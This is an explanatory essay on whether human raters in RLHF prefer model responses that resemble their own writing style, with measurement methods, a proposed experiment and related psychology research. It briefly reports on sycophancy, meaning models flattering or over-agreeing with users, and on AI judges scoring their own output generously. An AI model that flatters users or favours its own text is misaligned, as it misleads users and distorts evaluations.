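# Do Human Raters Prefer Model Responses That Resemble Their Own Writing?

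## How human ratings train a model, and what the question asks

Companies that build language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them partly on human judgments. A person, called a rater, reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce responses like the one chosen. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters' own writing habits may affect which responses they pick.

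Suppose a user asks why a kettle needs descaling. One response reads: "Limescale slows the heating and flakes into the water. Descale monthly if your water is hard." The other reads: "If you live somewhere with hard water, a little limescale stays behind every time the kettle boils. After a while it makes the kettle slower to heat, and bits of it start turning up in your tea, so it's worth descaling about once a month." Both are correct and give the same reasons and advice. A rater who writes two-line emails and strikes the adverbs out of her colleagues' drafts picks the short one. She may have picked it because short answers serve users better, or because it sounded like her own writing. The training data will contain a preference pair, meaning the two responses and a record of which one she chose, but not her reason for choosing it.

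### From a vote to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the OpenAI method that later work grew out of. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the same team supplied two kinds of data. The contractors wrote demonstrations, which are example answers, for about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors also ranked sets of four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 preference pairs. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which is higher for the response raters would probably choose. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model until its responses scored well with the reward model, with a penalty for differing too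 much from the version trained on demonstrations.

Most of the outputs that the contractors ranked came from models already trained on demonstrations their team had written, so they were partly judging imitations of their own team's writing. The models had learned from forty people's writing, so it would be surprising if any one contractor could have recognized her own style in the outputs. OpenAI had also selected the contractors partly for how highly its researchers scored their sample demonstrations and how closely their rankings agreed with the researchers' own.

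The pipeline has grown much longer since 2022. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, revised in November 2026, Lambert (2025) reports that models now write most of the demonstrations and that a growing share of training relies on automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Models also supply many of the preference votes. But the leading companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style. Any stylistic bias in raters' votes would therefore enter training at the stage that most affects the model's style.

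The usual statistical model of a vote is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score *q* and sets the chance that a rater chooses response *a* over response *b* at

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(q_a - q_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_a - q_b)}}$$

The chance that the rater picks an answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the two kettle answers are equally good, the difference is 0 and she should pick the short one half the time. If the short answer's resemblance to her own writing counts for as much as a 0.4 lead in quality, that chance rises to about 60%, the same as if the answer were actually better by 0.4. The next section adds a term for resemblance to the formula.

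Training does not separate the two cases either. The reward model is trained to score the responses raters chose above the ones they rejected, so its score absorbs, in the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), "whatever aspects of the response" the rater is using. In the standard set-up, the model receives the prompt and the response but no information about the rater. The preferences of raters who write tersely and those who write at length should therefore partly cancel out, while a preference that most raters share stays in the score, and further training can amplify it.

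Some developers skip the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the language model's own probabilities can do the same job. Take the model under training, π, and a frozen copy of it from before this stage, π_ref. For the training objective above, with its penalty for drift, the reward of a response *y* to a prompt *x* works out as

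$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences, the last term drops out when one compares two responses to the same prompt. What remains is a loss that a developer can compute straight from the preference pairs. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the push is stronger where the model currently has the pair in the wrong order. The rater's vote for the short kettle answer acts directly on the probability of those words.

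### Own style and its near neighbours

Style here means wording, sentence form, tone and layout, while content is what the response asserts or recommends. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences* (2025), a study of people talking with dialogue systems, makes nearly the same distinction. It treats stylistic similarity as how closely a system's utterances resemble the user's way of speaking, apart from what they mean.

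Style and substance are hard to separate, though. A longer answer usually contains more, and a list can be easier to act on than a paragraph. This problem has come up in public "arenas", websites where visitors compare two anonymous responses and vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which analyses about 137,000 votes from the French arena Compar:IA, describes an earlier study of the LMArena site that adjusted the rankings for length and formatting. The rankings changed, but the study could not determine whether style had biased the votes or had been a fair sign of a better answer.

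*Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses 1,800 pairs of creative writing matched on accuracy and length, so that the raters' votes rest mostly on taste. Standard reward models picked the raters' choice only 52.7% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Reward models that first wrote out their reasoning reached 81.8%. These models had no information about the individual raters, which suggests that much of the taste in these votes was shared and did not depend on each rater's own habits.

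So a rater can choose an answer for its style without favoring her *own* style. If raters prefer their own style, their choices should vary with how they write. In the kettle case, the terse rater would lean toward the short answer because she writes that way, and a colleague who writes long, friendly paragraphs would lean toward the other answer. If both choose the short answer, it is more likely that it is better written or that everyone in the office likes brevity.

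Even if raters' preferences vary with how they write, resemblance may not be the cause. People tend to write the way they think one should write. A rater who believes brevity is polite might write short emails and vote for short responses for that reason, in which case resemblance would predict her vote without causing it. Correlating people's prose with their choices probably can't rule this out on its own.

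Agreement differs from resemblance in writing style because it concerns content. Lambert defines sycophancy as over-agreeing with a user's stated beliefs, or flattering the user, even when that makes the answer less truthful. A rater who thinks descaling is a waste of time might reward a response that agrees, even if its prose is nothing like her own. In practice, a response can match both her opinions and her prose. Lambert mentions an unsettled question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also vote on the responses. The concern is sycophancy, but a rater who writes her own prompt gives the model a sample of both her opinions and her prose.

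People may also favour text because they wrote it. Raters seldom vote on their own work, so this is better studied in language models acting as judges, which often score their own output generously. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), researchers had another model rewrite both competing answers in one shared style, then measured this self-preference again. With the style differences reduced, it fell from 18.7% to 7.2% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3% to 1.4% for the larger Llama-3.1-70B. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that the effect is real but small, uneven, and due largely to style. It cites a comparison of 20 judges on pairs of equal quality, in which eight favoured their own text and nine marked it down. These results are not evidence about people, but they show that an experiment can separate the effects of style and authorship.

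### When a preference inflates a vote

Resemblance inflates a rating when it makes the rating higher than it would be under the standard the rater was instructed to apply. Whether this happens depends on the instructions, which vary a good deal.

NVIDIA's rating guidelines are among the most detailed that are public. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published them in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, for which they collected over 40,000 preference pairs from more than 6,400 raters. Raters were to put helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. Under the guidelines, length and complexity of language should not normally affect the ranking directly, but when two responses tie on everything else, raters may decide by length or by how complex they like the language to be.

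The kettle answers are equal in every other respect, so the terse rater has done nothing wrong under NVIDIA's rules. Her vote would be inflated if the longer answer had included something useful, such as a warning to unplug the kettle first, and she had still chosen the short one. It could also be inflated if she found the short answer clearer because its sentences are built like her own. Clarity is a legitimate criterion, so that vote would look proper to her and to anyone checking her work.

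OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. For borderline cases in those evaluations, contractors were to ask themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", which comes close to inviting personal taste. The contractors had not written the customers' prompts, however, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater could read a prompt differently from how its author meant it.

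In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) asked 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, to judge the "quality" of responses, and deliberately left the word undefined. Two raters judged each of 720 pairs and could choose either response or neither. They gave the same verdict 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.40, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Without a definition of quality, there is no standard by which to call any of these votes inflated. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but the tasks and answer options differed too much to attribute the difference to the instructions.

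Raters may not follow even detailed instructions. Lambert lists as an open question whether professional raters who are told to apply a set of preferences do so or fall back on their own values. He also points out that the "chosen" response in a pair is only the better of the two and need not be correct.

If the aim is to please the rater, her preference for responses that resemble her own writing is not an error. A terse writer training an assistant that only she will use should vote for the short answer. Some evaluation work takes this view, and *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) assesses models by the preferences of individual users. The preference becomes a problem when her vote is used to represent other people's preferences or to judge which answer is true.

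### Direct and indirect evidence

A direct test would collect prose that raters wrote unaided, have the same raters vote on assistant responses, and check whether they favour responses that resemble their own writing when quality is equal. No such study appears to have been published. Some existing datasets come close. NVIDIA's raters wrote 50 to 250 words to justify each helpfulness score, but they had to begin the first sentence in a prescribed way and could not use lists or first-person statements, so those passages probably reflect NVIDIA's house style more than the raters' own styles.

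The evidence is therefore indirect. Psychologists have studied whether people like those who resemble them, and whether text that is easy to read seems truer. Other researchers have built chatbots that match a user's manner, asked people to judge prose written in their own style, or measured how much raters differ from one another. Researchers have also studied the tastes that raters share. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), participants chose between two versions of a text, one of which had more of the words that human feedback had probably taught models to overuse. They chose that version 52.4% of the time. This preference was small but statistically significant, and it doesn't show whether the participants would have used those words in their own writing.

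## How to measure the effect and separate it from quality

To find out whether the terse rater picked the short kettle answer partly because it resembled her own writing, a researcher needs to measure how closely each answer resembles her prose and separate that resemblance from quality. Separating the two is harder than measuring resemblance, which is already difficult, and it is impossible with the wrong set of raters.

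### Putting a number on resemblance

The usual measure in psychology is language style matching (LSM). It compares how often two texts use function words, the small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "not". People choose these words mostly without noticing, and the counts depend less on topic than counts of nouns and verbs would. Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau (2025), in *Language Style Matching in Large Language Models*, use the standard version, which has eight categories: adverbs, articles, auxiliary verbs, conjunctions, impersonal pronouns, negations, personal pronouns and prepositions. The score for a category *c* is

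$$\text{LSM}_c = 1 - \frac{|f_c^1 - f_c^2|}{f_c^1 + f_c^2 + 0.0001}$$

where *f* is the share of each text's words that belong to the category, and the small constant prevents division by zero. The overall score is the average of the eight. It runs from 0 to 1, and 1 means that the two texts use every category at the same rate.

Suppose articles make up 5% of the words in the terse rater's emails, because she tends to drop them. The short kettle answer has 2 articles in 16 words (12.5%), so its article score is 1 − 7.5/17.5 = 0.57. The long one has 5 in 45 (11.1%), so its score is 1 − 6.1/16.1 = 0.62. On articles, the long answer is slightly closer to her writing, although anyone who knew her would say the short one sounds like her. They would be judging by sentence length and directness, which LSM doesn't measure. It also leaves out layout and the choice of nouns and verbs.

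Short texts are also a problem. The short kettle answer contains no impersonal pronoun such as "it", so it scores almost 0 in that category against any writer who uses one, and this one missing word lowers the highest possible average by an eighth. Durandard and colleagues warn that LSM may be less reliable on short utterances, and they left out conversations with fewer than 20 words per utterance, a rule that would have excluded the kettle answer. According to the guidance they cite for LIWC, the word-counting program behind these scores, most human conversations score between 0.83 and 0.94, and pairs of ordinary texts between 0.75 and 0.88. Those ranges are narrow, so two responses to the same prompt may differ very little in how closely they match a given rater.

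Style embeddings don't require a fixed list of words. A neural network turns each text into a long list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Training the network on authorship moves texts by the same writer closer together and texts by different writers further apart. The network can then pick up punctuation, capital letters or sentence rhythm without anyone having listed them in advance. However, nobody can say exactly what the numbers represent, and much of it is genre.

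In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested two such embeddings on 636 reference texts. For each text, the embedding had to place the right one of two candidates closer to the reference. When the wrong candidate came from a different author and was a different kind of writing, such as a song lyric instead of a work email, the embeddings succeeded 91% and 93% of the time. When only the author differed, both fell to about 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. BLEU, a crude count of shared word sequences, scored 70%. In the hardest test, a language model wrote both candidates, one after seeing a sample of the author's prose and the other without it, and the embeddings scored 56% and 58%. This test is much like a rater's comparison of two assistant responses. Jangra and colleagues note that the model may have imitated the author badly, which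 could explain some of the embeddings' errors.

Researchers can also ask outsiders to judge how closely a text resembles someone's writing. In *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026), students recruited online read an original and two rewrites, then chose the rewrite that sounded more like the original's author. Their agreement was only fair, at 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed somewhat more when the two rewrites differed more in style.

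Finally, researchers can ask the rater how much each response sounds like her own writing. This is the only direct measure of perceived similarity, and it includes anything she notices. But she is unlikely to notice how often she uses prepositions, and if she has just voted for a response, it may feel familiar because she liked it. Asking her before the vote reveals the purpose of the study. Perceived similarity can also differ from measured similarity.

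Errors in any of these measures usually make a real preference look smaller than it is, so a null result from a noisy measure does not rule out a preference.

### A term for resemblance

Let *x*ᵢ stand for the style of rater *i* and *y*ⱼ for the style of response *j*, each a list of numbers from one of the measures above. A simple definition of similarity is minus the squared distance between them:

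$$s_{ij} = -\lVert x_i - y_j \rVert^2$$

It is 0 when the styles are identical and falls as they move apart. Adding it to the Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$P_i(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(q_a - q_b + \beta\,(s_{ia} - s_{ib})\big)$$

where β is the weight that resemblance carries in the vote. If β is 0, only quality matters. Multiplying out the squares shows what votes can reveal about β:

$$s_{ia} - s_{ib} = 2\,x_i \cdot (y_a - y_b) - \big(\lVert y_a \rVert^2 - \lVert y_b \rVert^2\big)$$

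The rater's own squared term cancels because it appears in both similarities. The final bracket is the same for every rater, so in the votes it is indistinguishable from a difference in quality. Only the product of *x*ᵢ and (*y*ₐ − *y*ᵦ) depends on who is voting.

Even part of that product is common to all. Write x̄ for the average style of the raters and *d*ᵢ for rater *i*'s departure from it. The quantity inside σ becomes

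$$\underbrace{q_a - q_b + \beta\,(\bar{s}_a - \bar{s}_b)}_{\text{the same for every rater}} \; + \; 2\beta\, d_i \cdot (y_a - y_b)$$

where s̄ is a response's similarity to the average rater. From votes alone, nobody can work out how much of a response's common lead comes from being good and how much from sounding like the average rater. The votes carry information about β only through the ways raters differ from one another.

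Suppose we measure style only by wordiness, and the short kettle answer scores 1 and the long one 3. The terse rater's own writing also scores 1, and her chatty colleague's scores 3. If β is 0.1, the short answer gains 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 with the terse rater and loses 0.4 with the colleague. The table gives each person's chance of choosing the short answer.

| | Terse rater | Chatty colleague |
|---|---|---|
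| Equal quality, β = 0.1 | 60% | 40% |
| Short answer better by 0.5, β = 0.1 | 71% | 52% |
| Short answer better by 0.4, β = 0 | 60% | 60% |

In the middle row, both people lean toward the short answer, so comparing only the winners would show no disagreement. The preference for own style still shows, because one person leans more strongly than the other. Their totals before σ turns them into percentages are 0.9 and 0.1, a gap of 0.8. Dividing this gap by twice the product of the difference between the raters (2) and the difference between the answers (2) recovers β = 0.1.

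Suppose another terse writer replaces the chatty colleague. If the two answers are equal in quality and β is 0.1, both raters choose the short answer 60% of the time. They would do the same if the short answer were better by 0.4 and resemblance had no effect. Even a million votes from these two raters could not distinguish the two explanations. Distinguishing them would require raters whose writing styles differ, or a measure of quality that does not depend on raters.

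The more alike raters are as writers, the less a company that trains models can learn about β from their votes. Selecting contractors by how well they match the researchers' own judgments, as OpenAI did, probably makes them more alike as writers too.

The formula also distinguishes a preference for one's own style from individual taste in general. Raters may weigh features of a response differently for many reasons, but the own-style hypothesis predicts specifically that a rater gives extra weight to features that are unusually common in her own prose. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) applies a similar idea to machines. It estimates how strongly each of nine AI evaluators rewards or penalises features of a cover letter, and compares this with how much each AI writer uses them. All nine rewarded letters that were close to the job advertisement in an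 embedding and penalised letters with more paragraphs, which indicates shared taste. To show self-preference through style, an evaluator would have to reward a feature that its own letters use heavily, and do so more than the other evaluators. A human version of the analysis would use the raters' own prose in place of the models' letters.

### Ideal points, and features of which more is better

The similarity model assumes that each rater's ideal point is her own style, and that a response appeals to her less the further it is from that point in either direction. Most statistical models of scoring assume instead that more of the relevant quality always earns a higher score. Wang and Engelhard (2019), in *Exploring the Impersonal Judgments and Personal Preferences of Raters in Rater-Mediated Assessments*, illustrate the difference with cups of coffee that differ only in sugar. When people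 compare two cups, they always judge the one with more sugar to be sweeter, but each person has a favourite amount, so they may prefer the other cup if one is too sweet or not sweet enough.

Examiners want the first kind of judgment but may get the second. In an earlier study that Wang and Engelhard describe, students wrote essays from source articles. Some raters disliked essays that used too little of the sources, and others disliked essays that borrowed too much, so a low score could mean either.

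To look for ideal points, they fitted a model that places raters and essays on one scale and predicts higher scores where the two are close. They used the scores that 20 trained raters gave to 100 essays by American seventh-graders, and the model fitted well. For ideas and organisation, the standard deviation on the scale was 3.18 for the essays but only 0.26 for the raters' ideal points. For language use, the figures were 2.66 and 0.25. The raters had nearly the same ideal point, as one would hope after intensive training. But this analysis would give the same result for raters who were trained to use a rubric and raters who happened to share a taste.

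The study also shows that both kinds of feature can occur in one task. Raters generally preferred longer essays, but on language use they preferred a moderate amount of verb repetition to a lot or a little.

An ideal point inferred from scores shows only what a rater likes. Wang and Engelhard did not compare ideal points with the raters' own writing, and someone who writes two-line emails may love reading long novels. If raters' own style explains their votes, the amount of a feature they prefer has to vary with the amount in their own prose. Answers more extreme than anything a rater would write can help test this. Suppose a third kettle answer read "Limescale. Descale monthly." The terse rater should prefer it to the other short answer if she just likes brevity, but find it too clipped if she likes answers that resemble her own writing.

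### What else could produce the same pattern

Even a clear link between raters' prose and their votes could have explanations other than resemblance. Good writers, for example, may see faults that other people miss. If the terse rater edits reports for a living, a difference in quality may affect her votes twice as much as her colleague's, and because her own prose is polished, she will appear to favour text like her own. Votes from weak writers help to separate the two explanations. Weak writers should lean toward clumsy prose if resemblance drives votes, but if skill does, they should just be less sure which response is better and vote closer to 50–50.

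Models also copy the style of the prompt. Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, examined 7,960 conversations between 1,394 people and 21 models. Prompts that contained reasoning, respect, compassion or a personal story tended to draw responses with the same trait, and rudeness in the prompt was the strongest predictor of rudeness in the response. So when raters write their own prompts, their style shapes the responses before they vote. All the candidate responses may become more like the rater's writing, which leaves less difference between them to measure. A more capable model may also be better at matching the prompt's tone, and if so, a vote for the closest match is partly a vote for the better model. Kyrychenko and colleagues also found that people who wrote more toxic prompts gave toxic responses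 higher scores. The formula is meant to detect this kind of difference between raters, but a rude prompt may be a request for a rude joke, so the response may have matched what the rater asked for rather than how the rater usually writes.

Raters may also come to write like the models they read. Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Style*, looked for this effect over a short session. They asked 312 people to find an embassy on a map of a fictional city with the help of a chatbot, which was friendly and encouraging for about half of them and brief and businesslike for the rest. The friendly version wrote more words per turn, but its users did not write longer messages. Style embeddings gave no sign that people's writing moved toward the style of the chatbot they had used. Derner and colleagues could not say whether people had kept their own style or the embeddings had missed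 a change.

Word counts from the same conversations gave less clear results. In 15 of 37 word categories, people's usage correlated with NAVI's by more than chance would explain. The correlations were strongest for words about work (0.43) and numbers (0.39), and negative for conjunctions. Some of this may reflect the topic of each conversation, and NAVI was responding to the users as much as they were responding to it. Sessions lasted about ten minutes, so we can't infer much from the experiment about professional raters who read model prose every day for a year.

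The experiment also shows shared taste. Users of the friendly version rated their satisfaction about six points higher on a scale from 19 to 133. This average difference belongs in the part of the formula that is the same for every rater, and it doesn't show whether friendly writers liked the friendly version more.

Topic can also be mistaken for style. If the terse rater is a plumber and her writing samples are about boilers, an answer full of plumbing terms will look close to her style, but she may prefer it because she understands the terms. The drop from over 90% to 67% in the tests by Jangra and colleagues suggests how much of an apparent match in style can come from the kind of text. Topic affects LSM less because LSM ignores nouns and main verbs, but people also use function words differently in a complaint than in a recipe.

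A rater's beliefs about good writing may shape both her prose and her votes. This explanation is the hardest to rule out because experimenters can't randomly assign people a lifelong prose style. One partial remedy is to ask raters what they think good writing looks like and control for their answers. Another is to vary habits that few people have opinions about, such as whether a writer says "the report she wrote" or "the report that she wrote". If raters still favour their own habit, their beliefs about good writing are probably not the reason.

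### A decisive experiment

A study could address most of these problems with existing technology. It would first recruit people who write differently, say 100 terse writers and 100 expansive ones, with a mix of skill in each group. Each would write about 1,000 words without a chatbot's help, on several subjects unrelated to the later prompts. They would write these samples some weeks before seeing any responses, so that the responses could not influence their writing. Old emails or school essays would be better, if people would share them.

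The responses should come in pairs with matching content. For each of 60 prompts, the researchers would rewrite one good answer in both a clipped style and an expansive style, and independent checkers would confirm that the two versions make the same claims. Starting from one answer helps separate the effect of style from that of content. In *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting two different models' answers in a shared style reduced the AI judges' preference for their own answers but did not remove it, and the remaining preference may be due to content.

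Some of the rewrites could imitate individual raters' writing. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* suggests that this is feasible, since outsiders judged its rewrites closer to the original author's style than those of every competing method. Such a test can easily go wrong, however. Some of the competing rewrites contained leftover placeholders such as "[Your Name]", which could have tipped off the judges, so the researchers checked that the result held without them.

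Two versions with the same content can still differ in quality. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written texts with a model's rewrites and tended to prefer the rewrites, mainly for clarity and excitement. Every rater therefore has to judge every pair. The analysis can then estimate the average preference within each pair and test whether individual raters' departures from it are related to their own writing style. Raters in that study disagreed much more about trustworthiness and authenticity, and some strongly preferred the rewrites. A preference for one's own style could produce such a split, but so could different attitudes to AI.

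To help with the remaining confounds, the study could include pairs of responses in the same style, one with a planted error, to measure how well each rater notices quality. It could also include versions with a more extreme style than any rater's own prose, to test whether raters prefer a certain amount of a stylistic trait or always prefer more of it. The study should ask raters how much each response sounded like them only after they have voted on every pair.

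The number of votes needed is manageable. Suppose resemblance moves a vote by only two percentage points, about as much as the preference for overused words described earlier, so that terse raters choose the clipped version 52% of the time and expansive raters 48%. If all votes are independent, an 80% chance of detecting this four-point gap at the usual 5% significance threshold requires about 2,450 votes from each group. The design above would collect 6,000 from each. But votes by the same person are not independent, because her other tastes affect many of her choices, so adding raters would help more than adding pairs. Errors in measuring style would also increase the required sample.

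### Could existing data answer the question?

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) is one of two public datasets that contain both people's own writing and their judgments of responses. It covers 1,500 people from 75 countries, recruited in late 2023. Participants first wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave and a short description of their own values, and were asked not to use a language model for this. They then held up to six conversations. In each one they typed an opening prompt, saw replies from up to four of 21 models, and scored each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". At the end they wrote feedback, averaging 29 words per conversation. An anonymous ID links each participant's writing to their scores.

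PRISM links people's ratings to their own writing, which few preference datasets do. It was also collected at a good time, when only 7% of participants reported using language models every day and fewer people had had the chance to pick up a chatbot's habits. But it contains little writing from each person. Opening prompts average about 70 characters, and participants wrote their feedback after scoring and about the replies, so only the two survey texts are both independent and longer than a line or so. The models also had instructions to stay within 50 words. The limit was a sensible way to keep length from deciding the scores, but it removes much of the difference between terse and chatty replies.

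The larger problem is that people scored replies to their own prompts. Almost every reply has only one rater, so there are no other people's scores to use as a baseline for its quality. The models may also have copied the prompt's style. Kirk and colleagues found clusters of nearly identical prompts, including one in which seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists, and preferences still differed between people. But these clusters are too small to estimate β.

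A researcher could also do a rougher analysis at the level of models. The average participant scored 14 of the 21 models, and each model presumably had a recognisable style. The analysis would give each model a baseline score and test whether people whose survey texts resemble a model's usual prose score it higher than others do. The survey also recorded proficiency in English, which would help control for skill, since about four in ten participants were not native speakers. A positive result would be useful, though the echoing of prompts would leave it open to doubt. A null result would mean little because the survey texts contain so few words per person.

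In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the participants two years later to compare four models in blind conversations, and linked the new judgments to the old profiles. The new responses cannot have influenced the survey texts, which date from 2023. But the participants still wrote their own prompts, and most of the models were variants of the same Llama model, which probably narrowed the range of styles. Fine-tuning on individuals' own ratings gained little over fine-tuning on everyone's together, though this tests individual taste in general and not a preference for one's own style.

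OpenAssistant looks more promising at first. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe how more than 13,500 volunteers built a set of example conversations. The same volunteers could write prompts, write replies as the assistant, and rank replies to a prompt. About 95% of the 161,443 messages are human-written. A frequent contributor would have written thousands of words in the same form as the replies that raters judge. Several people also ranked the same replies, which mostly didn't happen in PRISM.

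The published data cannot be used this way, however, because Kilcher and colleagues merged the rankings from different volunteers into a single order. OpenAssistant's dataset card lists a user ID for whoever wrote each message and one rank per reply, but no field for who did the ranking. One could still test whether replies close to the average volunteer's style ranked higher, but votes cannot separate that part of the effect from quality.

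If the project still has the individual rankings and released them with anonymous IDs, researchers could run the test properly. They would have to exclude any set that contained the ranker's own reply, and keep a few very active volunteers from dominating the result. The volunteers also wrote under guidelines that asked for polite, concise and friendly replies, and they earned points when other people ranked their replies highly. The guidelines and the points would both have pushed them toward a common style, leaving less variation between raters for estimating β.

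## Why people may favour those who write as they do

The terse rater knows the author of the short kettle answer only from how the answer reads. Since the 1960s psychologists have studied a similar situation, in which people learn a few facts about a stranger and report how much they like the stranger. People tend to like strangers who resemble them, a tendency called similarity-attraction. Most of this research concerns shared opinions, and the work on shared language style mostly concerns conversation. A rater who compares two texts is usually neither learning a stranger's opinions nor having a conversation, so the same explanation may not apply to her.

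### Invented strangers

The American psychologist Donn Byrne devised the standard experiment in 1961. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to subjects such as religion and politics. Later they read a copy that someone else had supposedly completed, and rated how much they would like that person and enjoy working with them. The experimenters had filled in the copy themselves, matching the participant's answers on a chosen share of the items.

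In 1965 Byrne and Don Nelson varied the proportion and the number of agreements separately, and found that only the proportion affected attraction. On a scale from 2 to 14, attraction averaged about 6.6 for a stranger who agreed on nothing and about 12 for one who agreed on everything, rising in a nearly straight line between the two. Griffitt, a psychologist who used the same method, writes that laboratory experiments had repeatedly confirmed this linear relation. The relation has no threshold, so even a little more agreement should bring a little more liking.

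Psychologists disagree about why people like those who resemble them. Byrne argued that people find it rewarding to have their opinions confirmed, and that they associate the good feeling with whoever confirmed them.

But people may like similar strangers because they expect those strangers to like them back. Condon (1977), in *Implied Evaluation as a Mediator of the Attitude Similarity-Attraction Relationship*, found that this expectation accounted for the link between shared attitudes and attraction. Earlier work had reported that shared attitudes and being liked had separate effects. Condon objected that the analysis treated the two as independent when participants did not, since people who learn that a stranger shares their views will probably assume the stranger would approve of them. Singh, in *Reinforcement, affect, and interpersonal attraction*, had 30 people read about four invented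 strangers, who agreed with them on everything or nothing and judged them favourably or unfavourably. The stranger's judgment affected attraction more than shared attitudes did. This makes Condon's explanation plausible, but being liked could strongly affect attraction without being the reason that similarity does.

A third explanation is that people infer good qualities from shared views. Someone who thinks her own opinions are sensible is likely to think that a stranger who shares them is sensible too. Griffitt's participants expected to solve a problem faster with a partner whose attitudes matched their own. Griffitt took this as support for the reward theory, but the participants may also have assumed that similar people were more capable. Montoya and Horton (2013), in *A meta-analytic investigation of the processes underlying the similarity-attraction effect*, compared the reward and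 inference explanations across 240 laboratory studies. The effect of similarity on attraction varied with how central the attitudes were and how salient the information was, and the overall pattern mostly fitted the inference explanation.

One of the older experiments found an effect especially close to inflated rating. Observers watched a stranger do a verbal learning task, supposedly receiving an electric shock for each mistake. The stranger worked for the experimenters and performed identically for every observer, but observers who believed that the stranger shared their attitudes rated the performance more favourably. Like raters of model responses, they were judging the quality of work, but they had watched a person do it, and the resemblance was in attitudes rather than writing.

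### Similarity that people have and similarity that they feel

Montoya, Horton and Jeffrey Kirchner's *Is Actual Similarity Necessary for Attraction?* (2008) is a meta-analysis of 313 laboratory and field studies. Attraction correlated at 0.47 with actual similarity and at 0.39 with perceived similarity, both large effects by the standards of social psychology. The effect of actual similarity was largest when people never met, smaller after a short interaction, and not significant in existing relationships. Perceived similarity predicted attraction in all three settings.

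Later research on couples and dating fits this pattern. At one speed-dating event, where people met about 12 others for four minutes each, perceived similarity predicted romantic liking and actual similarity did not. PsyPost's *Similarity in long-term romantic couples probably matters less than we think* reports on a review that found only a modest and inconsistent link between similarity and how well long-term relationships go.

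Actual similarity matters most when people don't meet, and a rater never meets the author, so raters may not be immune to its effect. But Byrne's participants had little to judge by except a list of opinions, laid out so that agreement was easy to see. An assistant response also contains facts, advice and sometimes mistakes, and nobody points out to the rater that its sentences are about as long as her own.

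Liking can also cause perceived similarity. In *Exposure Effects in Person Perception*, Moreland and Zajonc showed people photographs of faces, some of them many times. The participants found the familiar faces more likeable and also more similar to themselves, and the extra liking explained most of the extra similarity. A rater's votes could therefore correlate strongly with her own reports of similarity even if resemblance had never influenced a vote.

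### Matching in conversation

Resemblance in language differs from resemblance in opinions because people can adjust their language as they go. According to communication accommodation theory, as Durandard and colleagues describe it, people match each other's ways of communicating to be liked and to build rapport. In *Linguistic Style Accommodation Shapes Impression Formation and Rapport in Computer-Mediated Communication*, Muir, Joinson and colleagues (2017) varied how much power people had in instant-messaging conversations and found that those with little power were more likely to match their partner's style. A close match may therefore reflect deference as well as affection.

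The University of Texas at Austin's *What Mimicking One's Language Style May Mean About the Relationship* (2010) reports that people even match the style of written questions. Students who were asked a question in a flighty "Valley girl" voice used "like" and "sorta" in their answers. The same researchers, Molly Ireland and James Pennebaker, also studied the letters that Sigmund Freud and Carl Jung exchanged almost weekly for seven years. The two men's styles matched more closely in the years of mutual admiration than when the relationship was ending bitterly. Poems by married couples, including Elizabeth Barrett and Robert Browning, also matched more closely in the happier periods of the marriage. In both the letters and the poems, the writers' feelings may well have changed how they wrote.

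The best-known figures come from two studies of dating and couples that used language style matching (LSM), the function-word score described in the previous section. The first covered 40 four-minute speed dates between students at Northwestern University. The odds that both people wanted to meet again roughly tripled with each standard deviation increase in LSM. Mutual interest followed 33.3% of the dates with above-median LSM (six of 18) and 9.1% of the rest (two of 22). With only eight successful dates, the estimate is very imprecise, and its standard error is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a nearly ninefold increase in the odds.

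The second study recorded ten days of instant messages from 86 couples who messaged each other every day. Three months later, 76.7% of the couples with above-median LSM were still together, compared with 53.5% of the others. The odds of staying together almost doubled with each standard deviation increase in LSM.

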